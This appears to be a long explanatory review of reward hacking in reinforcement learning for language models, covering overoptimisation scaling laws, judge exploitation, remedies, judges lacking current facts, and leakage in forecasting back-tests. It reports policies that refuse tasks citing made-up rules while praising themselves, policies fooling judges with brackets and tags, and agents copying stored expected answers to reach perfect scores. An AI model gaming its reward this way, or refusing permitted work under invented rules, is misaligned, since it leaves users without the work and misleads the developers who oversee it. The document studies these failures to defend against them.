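Suppose quality and noise both average 0 and have equal variance. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2. If the noise has three times the variance of the quality, the expected quality is only 1. In both cases expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise makes optimisation less effective but never harmful. If quality falls as the score rises, either the noise has a different distribution or one of the other effects is responsible.

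### The first careful measurement

Tracking true quality during training takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

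They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL distance*, which expresses in nats how far a policy's outputs have moved from those of the policy it started as. To calculate it, one takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes an output than the old one did, and averages this over the new policy's outputs. If every output is ten times more likely than before, the KL distance is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. For best-of-n selection there is a simple formula:

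KL distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and R the rise in the gold score since the start, in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted their results well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how quickly the true score improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held.

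The table works through the best-of-n formula with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gain in true score, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. The first ten add 0.90, and the other 1,390 add only 0.35. Past the peak, the gain falls very slowly because d grows with the square root of log n. A developer with these values would run out of compute long before best-of-n sampling substantially reduced the gain.

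Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grows in proportion to the steps. The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, whatever the values of α and β. If both patterns hold, a policy that reaches its best after 1,000 steps will have lost its entire gain after about 2,700.

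KL distance is a poor way to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning requires a far larger KL distance for the same improvement. At the same proxy score, the two methods had much more similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, but β fell steadily as it grew. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels raised the gold score considerably, while making four passes over the same labels did not raise it. A larger policy did not overoptimise its proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL distance, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

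In a forum discussion of the paper, its first author, posting as leogao, lists three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The reward model does not fit its data perfectly, it becomes less reliable on unfamiliar outputs, and the data may not reflect what the labellers really wanted. The experiment leaves out the third gap, because a model supplies the labels and its choices are correct by definition. That gap can matter a great deal in practice. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, which fooled the people judging it.

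Gao and colleagues also expected their results to contain no adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model. They warned that the trends might not hold for models strong enough to do so.

### Policies that deceive the gold standard

Liu and colleagues later found adversarial effects in a similar experiment, which compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. To make the judges, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its 0-to-9 scores. They then trained policies against these judges with GRPO.

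Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their gold-standard score fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell.

Policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept getting higher scores from the gold standard. The table compares judges by their agreement with the gold standard before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

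| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold standard's score for the final policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
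| Reasoning, 8B, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

How often a judge agreed with the gold standard did not predict the result of training against it. The judge in the fifth row agreed less often than three of the four judges that led to low scores.

The high scores would have looked like a success if the researchers had not read the outputs. They checked about 100 answers from one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused the user's request, cited a made-up rule as the reason, and added text praising its own response. The gold-standard judge's instructions already included measures against manipulation, because the team had seen similar outputs in early trials. The judge still gave these answers high scores after the team tried several further changes to its instructions.

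The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a rival model's. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but 39.1% on hard prompts. A policy trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both.

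A likely explanation is that the successful judges had learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning, including its weaknesses. An output that fooled one of these judges would then tend to fool the gold standard too. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the benchmark result does not show how well the strategy would work on unrelated judges. The strategy also worked less well on Arena-Hard for the policies trained from two Qwen models.

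Developers can use a stronger judge to detect that a policy has hacked a weaker one, but a high score from the stronger judge may only mean that the policy has hacked both. Reading even a few dozen outputs would have exposed this strategy, because a person can tell at once that the policy has not done the task.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

Most judges have many weaknesses, and a policy may exploit only one or two of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one from a quantity they call *exposure*:

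exposure = how often the policy produces a flawed pattern × how often the judge accepts it

To estimate how many answers with a given flaw will be rewarded in a training step, multiply the number of answers in the step by the share that have the flaw and by the rate at which the judge passes them. Suppose a step has 256 answers. A flaw that appears in 4% of them and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times per step. One that appears in 1.2% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.8 times. The policy should learn the first flaw earlier, even though the judge is much more likely to accept the second.

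To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 patterns that judges sometimes mistake for correct answers, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim that the answer is right. The original policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the team fine-tuned it to produce each pattern at one of three rates, and varied the rates between runs. Before reinforcement learning began, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often each judge accepted it.

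The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted this first pattern in 6 runs, and the policy's rate alone predicted it in 2. A pattern with twice the exposure took hold in about half as many steps.

In each of six further runs, the team added only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different patterns, and exposure pointed to the correct one every time.

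All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time, compared with 76% for the easy ones. GRPO helps to explain this. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer has

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The factor of 7/8 comes from a slightly different way of calculating the standard deviation. The advantage is 1.9 when q = 0.2, which was typical of hard problems early in training, and 0.7 when q = 0.64, which was typical of easy ones. A flawed answer to an easy problem gains less because most of the honest answers in its group also earn the reward. But the hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

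The study also includes a case in which the more accurate judge was easier to exploit. Fine-tuning had raised a judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the most successful exploit patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. An accuracy test on ordinary answers can't detect this weakness, because those answers almost never contain such patterns.

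At the other extreme, a small specialised judge called xVerify accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A judge can therefore be robust to known flaws, although the policy might have found others in a longer run.

Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. Once a pattern fills most of the answers, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it, as happened in several runs. The main runs were also somewhat unnatural, because the artificial patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. In three comparison runs without them, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. A larger policy trained for longer would have more chances to find a flaw by itself, including flaws that nobody has listed.

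### KL penalties and early stopping

A remedy can either delay hacking, so that the policy improves for longer before it gets worse, or prevent it, so that training can safely continue. The most common remedy is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's KL distance from its starting point. This keeps the policy near that point, where the judge is more reliable.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty was equivalent to stopping early. At any given KL distance, policies trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as those trained without it. The penalty did raise the proxy's score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. leogao reports seeing the same behaviour in other environments, but says that it disappeared with some other training settings, and is less confident in it than in the paper's other results. Liu and colleagues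 added a KL penalty when training against non-reasoning judges, and the policies still hacked the judges.

A weak KL penalty delays hacking. A strong one can stop the policy from ever reaching the judge's errors, but it also keeps the policy from learning much.

Stopping early works only if the developer knows when to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which, every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar questions. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. The paper warns that the stronger judge can also be wrong, and the outputs that deceived gpt-oss-120b would have produced no such gap.

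Researchers can more precisely test methods for detecting reward hacking when they know which of the judge's flaws the policy might exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases, which lets them identify when hacking begins. They also explore using an AI agent to look for that point in the training logs.

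### Gradient regularisation

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in any direction. Gradient regularisation instead steers it away from regions where small changes greatly alter the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that hacking often relies on such regions. For example, if adding a few brackets to a wrong answer sharply raises its score, the judge is probably mistaken, because the answer is no better.

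The method maximises

average reward − γ × ‖∇J‖²

The gradient ∇J measures how the average reward changes with each of the policy's parameters, so ‖∇J‖² is large where the reward changes steeply. γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method estimates how the steepness is changing by taking a small trial step along the gradient and calculating the gradient again. In one test, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

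Ackermann and colleagues compared this with a KL penalty and with no regularisation. The first row of the table shows how often the policy's answers beat reference answers in comparisons. The other rows show accuracy on school mathematics problems after training with either a language-model judge or a program that checked the answer and its format. The judge received the correct answer along with the policy's.

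| Policy and reward | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, reward model | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| 1.5B, language-model judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B, language-model judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, checking program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, checking program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

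Without regularisation, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost completely lost its ability to solve the problems when trained against the judge. Smaller policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. A KL penalty prevented the collapse in this experiment. This is compatible with the idea that the penalty acts like early stopping, since a policy that stays close to its starting point may not find the judge's errors before training ends. With the checking program, the penalty lowered the smallest policy's score from 52.1% to 44.2%.

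Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every row. But the policies trained with the checking program and no regularisation did better than those trained with the judge and the best regularisation, by about 5 points for the larger policy and 11 for the smaller one. Where a checking program was available, using it helped more than adding regularisation to training with the judge.

Regularisation helped even with the checking program. Without it, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy focused too much on the reward for correct formatting, which is easier to earn. On the most difficult group in a harder set of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score without regularisation rose from 11.7% to 15.2%, then fell to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, it reached 16.2%.

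In these tests, gradient regularisation prevented the visible kinds of hacking for as long as training lasted. Ackermann and colleagues point out that it may fail, and could even make hacking worse, if a judge's error covers a wide area instead of a narrow peak. For instance, a judge that favours long answers probably does so across many wordings, so small changes in the policy would not make the reward jump. The mathematical argument also assumes that outputs vary continuously, but text does not, so the case for using the method on language models rests on the experiments. The largest policy in those experiments had 3 billion parameters.

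### Rubrics

A rubric can reduce a judge's freedom to reward irrelevant features. In rubric-based training, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A policy can exploit this reward by getting the judge to mark an unmet criterion as met, or by meeting every criterion with an answer that is bad in ways the rubric does not mention. For example, a medical answer that gives all five pieces of advice on a checklist but also recommends a dangerous dose still gets a reward of 1 if no criterion covers the dose.

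Stronger judges reduce the first problem but can't solve the second. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a strong judge, then compared its answers with the original model's. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when using the rubrics. Without rubrics, judges of the same class preferred the original model on 78.4%. Judges can also be wrong without a rubric, so only medical experts could settle which model was better, but such a large reversal makes it very likely that the rubrics omitted something important.

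Liu and colleagues had the gold standard write a separate rubric for each request. The rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold standard from 41.7 to 60.9, and a fine-tuned judge's from 87.8 to 89.7. The policies trained against the fine-tuned judge still hacked it.

*Rubric Dropout* proposes randomly removing some of the rubric's criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the policy to specialise in a few criteria that the judge marks too generously, but it cannot add criteria that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses such gaps by repairing the rubrics before training starts.

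Rewriting a rubric may not change a judge's behaviour much. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on several months of running AI systems that improve other AI systems' prompts. In one project, a judge rated the quality of 54 software projects. With the first rubric, its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 46.3% of the time. Four rounds of rewriting, which included stricter definitions and upper limits on scores for certain defects, never raised that rate. Agreement then rose to 51.9% when Wahi left the rubric's wording unchanged but required the judge to write its reasons before its score. The reference ratings for 39 of the projects came from a model that engineers had calibrated, so these percentages mostly measure agreement with another model.

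Better rubrics therefore at most delay hacking. They can prevent a particular exploit if someone identifies it and adds a suitable criterion, and the judge applies that criterion correctly.

### Panels

Liu and colleagues suggested using several judges, or several sets of instructions, but did not test this in training. leogao doubted that the simplest version would help much, and said that ten small reward models would probably do a lot worse than a single model ten times as large.

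We can use exposure to estimate what a panel of judges can do. Suppose a flawed pattern appears in 4% of the 256 answers in a step, and each judge accepts it 60% of the time. The calculations below assume the judges' errors are independent unless stated otherwise.

| Who must accept the answer | Flawed answers accepted | Rewarded flawed answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 6.1 |
| Two of three judges | 65% | 6.6 |
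| All three judges | 22% | 2.2 |
| All three judges, who always err together | 60% | 6.1 |
| All three judges, one of whom accepts the pattern only 0.4% of the time | at most 0.4% | at most 0.04 |

Majority voting slightly increases the reward for exploiting this flaw, because it amplifies whatever most judges already tend to do. Requiring every judge to accept cuts that reward by almost two-thirds if the judges' errors are independent. Based on the timing that Lyu and colleagues found, the policy would then need nearly three times as many steps to exploit the flaw, so requiring unanimity would only delay the exploitation.

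The last row comes closest to prevention. In the main runs, no pattern with fewer than about 1.9 expected rewards per step took hold. A single judge with a veto keeps the rewards far below this if it almost never accepts the pattern. However, this protects only against flaws that judge recognises, and continued training favours any flaw that gets past the whole panel.

### Rule-based checks

A developer who knows about a flaw can write a rule that automatically rejects outputs that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues tried this by repeating four of their runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often. The policy exploited the same pattern as before, because the blocked one had not been the first to take hold. In the other two they blocked the pattern that had taken hold first, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later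 than in the original runs.

Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall. Producing the pattern therefore gave the policy almost no advantage, and the policy learned a pattern with lower exposure instead.

Blocking one exploit at a time therefore delays hacking, but some rules remove a whole route to the reward. Wahi describes agents that scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts after finding copies of the expected answers stored on their computer. In a clean environment without file access, where no agent could read the answers however much doing so would raise its score, the same system scored 68.1%.

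Wahi discovered this cheating by accident. One of the 47 cases had a faulty expected answer that no honest analysis could produce, yet the agents passed it. The systems now include such impossible cases on purpose, and a perfect score leads to an investigation. These cases can expose copied answers even when nobody knows how an agent obtained them, but an agent that deliberately failed the impossible cases would escape notice.

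Wahi also lets fixed rules overrule the language model that reviews each proposed change to a prompt. The rules limit the number of edits, reject text that tells an agent to read files, and check that the new prompt still produces output in the right format. If a change passes the rules and the review, the system measures the agent's pass rate again and reverses the change if the rate has fallen. Over about 50 rounds, the rules and measurements stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both checks but lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%.

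When a system exploits a judge, measuring again with the same judge doesn't reveal the problem. In another of Wahi's examples, a language model changed an agent's prompt so that the agent's explanations used terms the judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. To detect the problem, someone had to compare the defects the agent found with those that human reviewers had marked.

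## Facts that only the current world can settle

A judge can accept a wrong answer because it lacks a fact, and a better rubric or a larger panel of judges will not supply that fact. How to get the missing fact depends on where it can be found.

### Where the answer lies

| Where the answer lies | Example | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| In rules and facts already known | Whether a theorem follows from its axioms | Reasoning or computation |
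| In records from before the judge's training data ends | Who was prime minister of Ukraine in 2022 | The judge's memory |
| In later records | Who is prime minister now | A search, or a document in the prompt |
| In no record yet | Whether a new compound binds to a protein, whether an answer helped this user, who will win the next election | An experiment, a question to the user, or waiting |

Questions move between these groups. An election result is in no record until officials count the votes. After that, a search can find it, and a judge trained on later data may have learned it. The compound is a borderline case, because the laws of physics largely determine whether it binds. A sufficiently accurate calculation could give the answer, but such calculations are often infeasible or depend on details nobody has measured, so someone usually has to test the compound in a laboratory, as with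 shortlisted catalysts.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date on which its training data ends, but it is only approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. The model did not identify a meeting when asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly described a meeting on 15 November. It may have guessed the date, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Developers also add recent facts by hand. The standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024.

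### When an office changes hands

On 17 July 2025, Ukraine's parliament confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister in place of Denys Shmyhal. Suppose that in autumn 2025 a developer trains a policy that can read recent news, using a judge whose training data ends in June 2025. The developer asks the policy 16 times who Ukraine's prime minister is and gives the judge no reference answer. The policy names Svyrydenko 4 times and Shmyhal 12 times.

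The judge gives the old name a reward of 1 and the new name a reward of 0. Under GRPO, each wrong answer then has an advantage of about +0.58 and each right one about −1.73, so training makes the right answer rarer. Learning stops once all 16 attempts name Shmyhal. By then the average reward has risen from 0.75 to 1, so the training appears to have succeeded.

Other judges with the same cutoff would make the same mistake, so voting would not help. A judge given today's date could infer that the office may have changed hands and abstain from grading the question. Training would then not reinforce the error, but the policy would not learn the new name either.

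### Judges that overrule the reference

The obvious fix is to put the new name in the judge's prompt as the reference answer. This works only if the judge follows the reference when it contradicts what the judge learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took questions with known answers and replaced each reference with either a plausible alternative or an unrelated name or term of the same type. The judges then graded one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the old. They were told to go by the reference, so they should have marked the first answer correct and the second wrong.

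The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the judges lost when the reference changed. FreshQA is a set of questions, some of which are about facts that change over time.

| Judge | Science, unrelated | Science, plausible | FreshQA, unrelated | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
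| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell to 49.8%, no better than guessing, when the references were unrelated. The judges usually erred by rejecting answers that matched the reference. When Lee and colleagues chose replacement references that agreed with what a judge had learned in training, the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore do the task, but they relied more on what they had learned than on the prompt.

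Instructions helped GPT-4o only partly. On the science questions with unrelated references, a firmer prompt reduced its loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Reasoning made it more likely to reject a reference that looked absurd. With plausible references, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

A new prime minister is usually a known politician, so a real change of office resembles the plausible replacements more than the unrelated ones. The judges also followed the reference more readily on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones, perhaps because their memories of such facts were weaker. The largest losses in the table therefore probably overstate the danger for news. GPT-5's results suggest that newer judges have mostly overcome the bias toward their own knowledge. However, *Task Matters* (2025) reports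 that GPT-5.2's performance suffered most from conflicts between its prompt and its learned knowledge, and infers that stronger models may make the bias in judging worse.

A judge that always follows its references would also cause problems, because references contain mistakes and the judge would pass them on to the policy.

### Why more computation does not reveal a new fact

If a judge has no reference and no way to look up the answer, a developer might hope that a longer chain of reasoning, a debate between copies, or a million samples would reveal it. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, rules this out. Let F be the new fact, M the fixed model, and Y anything computed from M and random numbers that are independent of both M and F. Then

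I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; M)

Here I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Kumar and colleagues use the same inequality to explain why a judge cannot find an error that shows up only in a document it has not seen.

To see why it holds, imagine two worlds that are identical until the model's training data ends. Candidate A wins the next election in one of them and candidate B wins in the other. The model has the same parameters in both worlds, so it produces the same answers with the same probabilities. Nothing it writes can show which world it is in. If the evidence before the cutoff gives A a 70% chance, the remaining uncertainty is

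−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

and it stays at 0.88 bits however long the model thinks. The announcement of the result removes all of it.

The inequality also applies to training. A policy trained on a judge's scores can learn facts that the judge contains and the policy lacks, for example if the judge has a later training cutoff. But the two together cannot learn a fact that neither contains unless someone adds outside information through the prompts, the choice of examples, or the rewards.

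The theorem limits a model's information but not its ability, because it assumes the model has unlimited computing power. It therefore counts everything that follows from what the model knows as already known. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so the theorem treats anyone who has the number as having the factors too. In practice, finding them takes work, and for a number with hundreds of digits it can take more work than anyone can do.

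Computation can turn implicit knowledge into answers a model can use, which is why a proof can surprise a mathematician who already accepted its axioms. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, and AlphaZero's practice games made some of that knowledge usable without adding any facts about the outside world. Cowsik and colleagues expected models to learn general patterns from self-play, not the particular facts of any dataset. A model may also have learned two facts without combining them, such as the date of an election and a rule that bars the current president from standing again. By reasoning, it can infer that the office will change hands, but not who will win.

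### Judges that can look things up

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that gather evidence before giving a verdict. A judge might compare a dosage in a medical answer with current prescribing information, or run a programmer's code instead of relying on a claim that it works. Some judges follow a fixed list of checks, while others use the result of each check to choose the next.

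These judges can exceed the limit above because every useful check brings in information from outside the model. A search retrieves records that people made of events, and running code shows what the software does. For example, if an airline agent claims to have cancelled a booking, a judge can check the airline's database.

Looking something up usually takes far fewer resources than running an experiment, but the number of searches grows with the size of the training run. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would need 332,800 searches if one search served all 16 answers to a question, and 16 times as many if each answer made different claims and needed its own search.

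Errors in the pages the judge finds can also become errors in its judgments. An hour after the vote in Kyiv, many pages would still have named Shmyhal as prime minister. Dates on web pages can be wrong too. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a page that was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. People can also publish false pages for a judge to find. A policy trained against a judge that searches the web would be rewarded for citing pages that mislead the judge, and a policy with permission to publish could write those pages itself.

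You et al. compared published and reproduced scores for five of these judges on three benchmarks and found uneven improvements. The benchmarks mostly test agreement with people's preferences, which often requires no outside evidence, so they may understate the value of looking things up.

Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge the source helped more than switching to a much more expensive judge, so a successful search can improve judging considerably. A judge that has to find the source itself could do worse. In their tests, hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors the judge caught by 2 to 5 percentage points.

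A bad search can also be worse than none. In a related test, where models answered questions instead of acting as judges, Llama-3.1-8B was right 31.6% of the time with no material and Claude Haiku 4.5 44.6%. With the right material, their accuracy rose to 92.6% and 94.8%. With irrelevant material, both fell to about 20%.

### Training on events that have happened

Forecasting is a clean test of real-world feedback because a model gives the probability of an event, which then either happens or doesn't, so no judge has to decide who was right. Researchers usually score the forecast with the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. On average, forecasters score best by stating their true beliefs.

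Waiting for events would make training very slow, so developers take a model whose training data ended some time ago and ask it about events that have happened since. The answers are already known but are not in the model's training data.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before it closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative of the Brier score. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because it memorized the outcomes when it saw questions repeatedly. They also trained a version with an additional 100,000 automatically generated questions. The table shows that version's results on 1,265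 later questions, with seven forecasts per question combined into one. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. Most of the team worked for Lightning Rod Labs, the company that generated the additional questions.

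Uncertain outcomes also exposed a problem with ordinary GRPO. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half of a group's forecasts are 90% while the other half are 100%. The 100% forecasts score 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the 90% forecasts score better on average. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which turns both differences into advantages of +1 and −1. The 100% forecasts then get +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the other time, so training favours overconfidence. With this version of GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were within 10 points of 0% or 100%. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%, although some of the model's text became garbled.

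A follow-up paper, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), reports that training on resolved events improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also outperformed a model about seven times its size.

News articles can provide many more questions than betting sites. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as the name of a new prime minister. The model being trained gave an answer and its confidence in it. The article supplied the correct answer, so the judge, a small language model, only had to check whether the two answers matched.

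Rewarding accuracy alone made the model badly calibrated. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct guess at 10% confidence received a reward of only 0.19. Adding one point for every correct answer raised that reward to 1.19, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025.

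Both practice and current evidence mattered. Giving models news from up to a month before each event raised their accuracy by 9% to 18%. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jeen and colleagues (2026) in which training improved a forecaster's score by 7 points with research notes in its prompt and by 3 points without them.

Afifi's team went further and let the model run its own searches during training. After training on 2,113 Polymarket questions, its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 test questions it had a Brier score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper presents it as ahead of every frontier model tested, but the lead is probably too small to mean anything, and all the models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The betting crowd scored 0.189. The questions were hard, since the team had left out those on which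 the crowd was nearly certain, but the result shows better calibration more than an ability to predict events.

### Answers that leak into back-tests

*Back-testing* means asking a model to predict events that have already happened. It fails if the model can find out what happened. El Lahib and colleagues searched for evidence on 393 settled questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figure was 55%. Some pages had changed since publication, and others had links to newer articles in the margin.

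The leaks improved scores substantially. On 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when given only clean pages and 0.108 when given the pages with serious leaks. It scored 0.244 without any pages, so almost all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks. The same model labelled the leaks, though its labels mostly agreed with people's.

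A question can reveal its own answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking a forecaster, as if in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If the forecaster knows that the test takes place in 2025 and that the answer is settled, it can deduce that the answer is no.

Leaked answers also damage training, because the policy learns to spot the answer instead of forecasting. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected at one stage contained the answer in their text, and that training on unfiltered questions made the model worse. They also used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of search engines.

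Even a faint memory of the outcome can inflate a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull on the honest forecast. If the pull covers a share w of the distance to the true outcome, the Brier score falls by

honest Brier score × w(2 − w)

Suppose a forecast would be 40% without leaked information, and the event happens. The Brier score is 0.36, where 0 is perfect. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That drop is 75% of the improvement that would come from knowing the answer.

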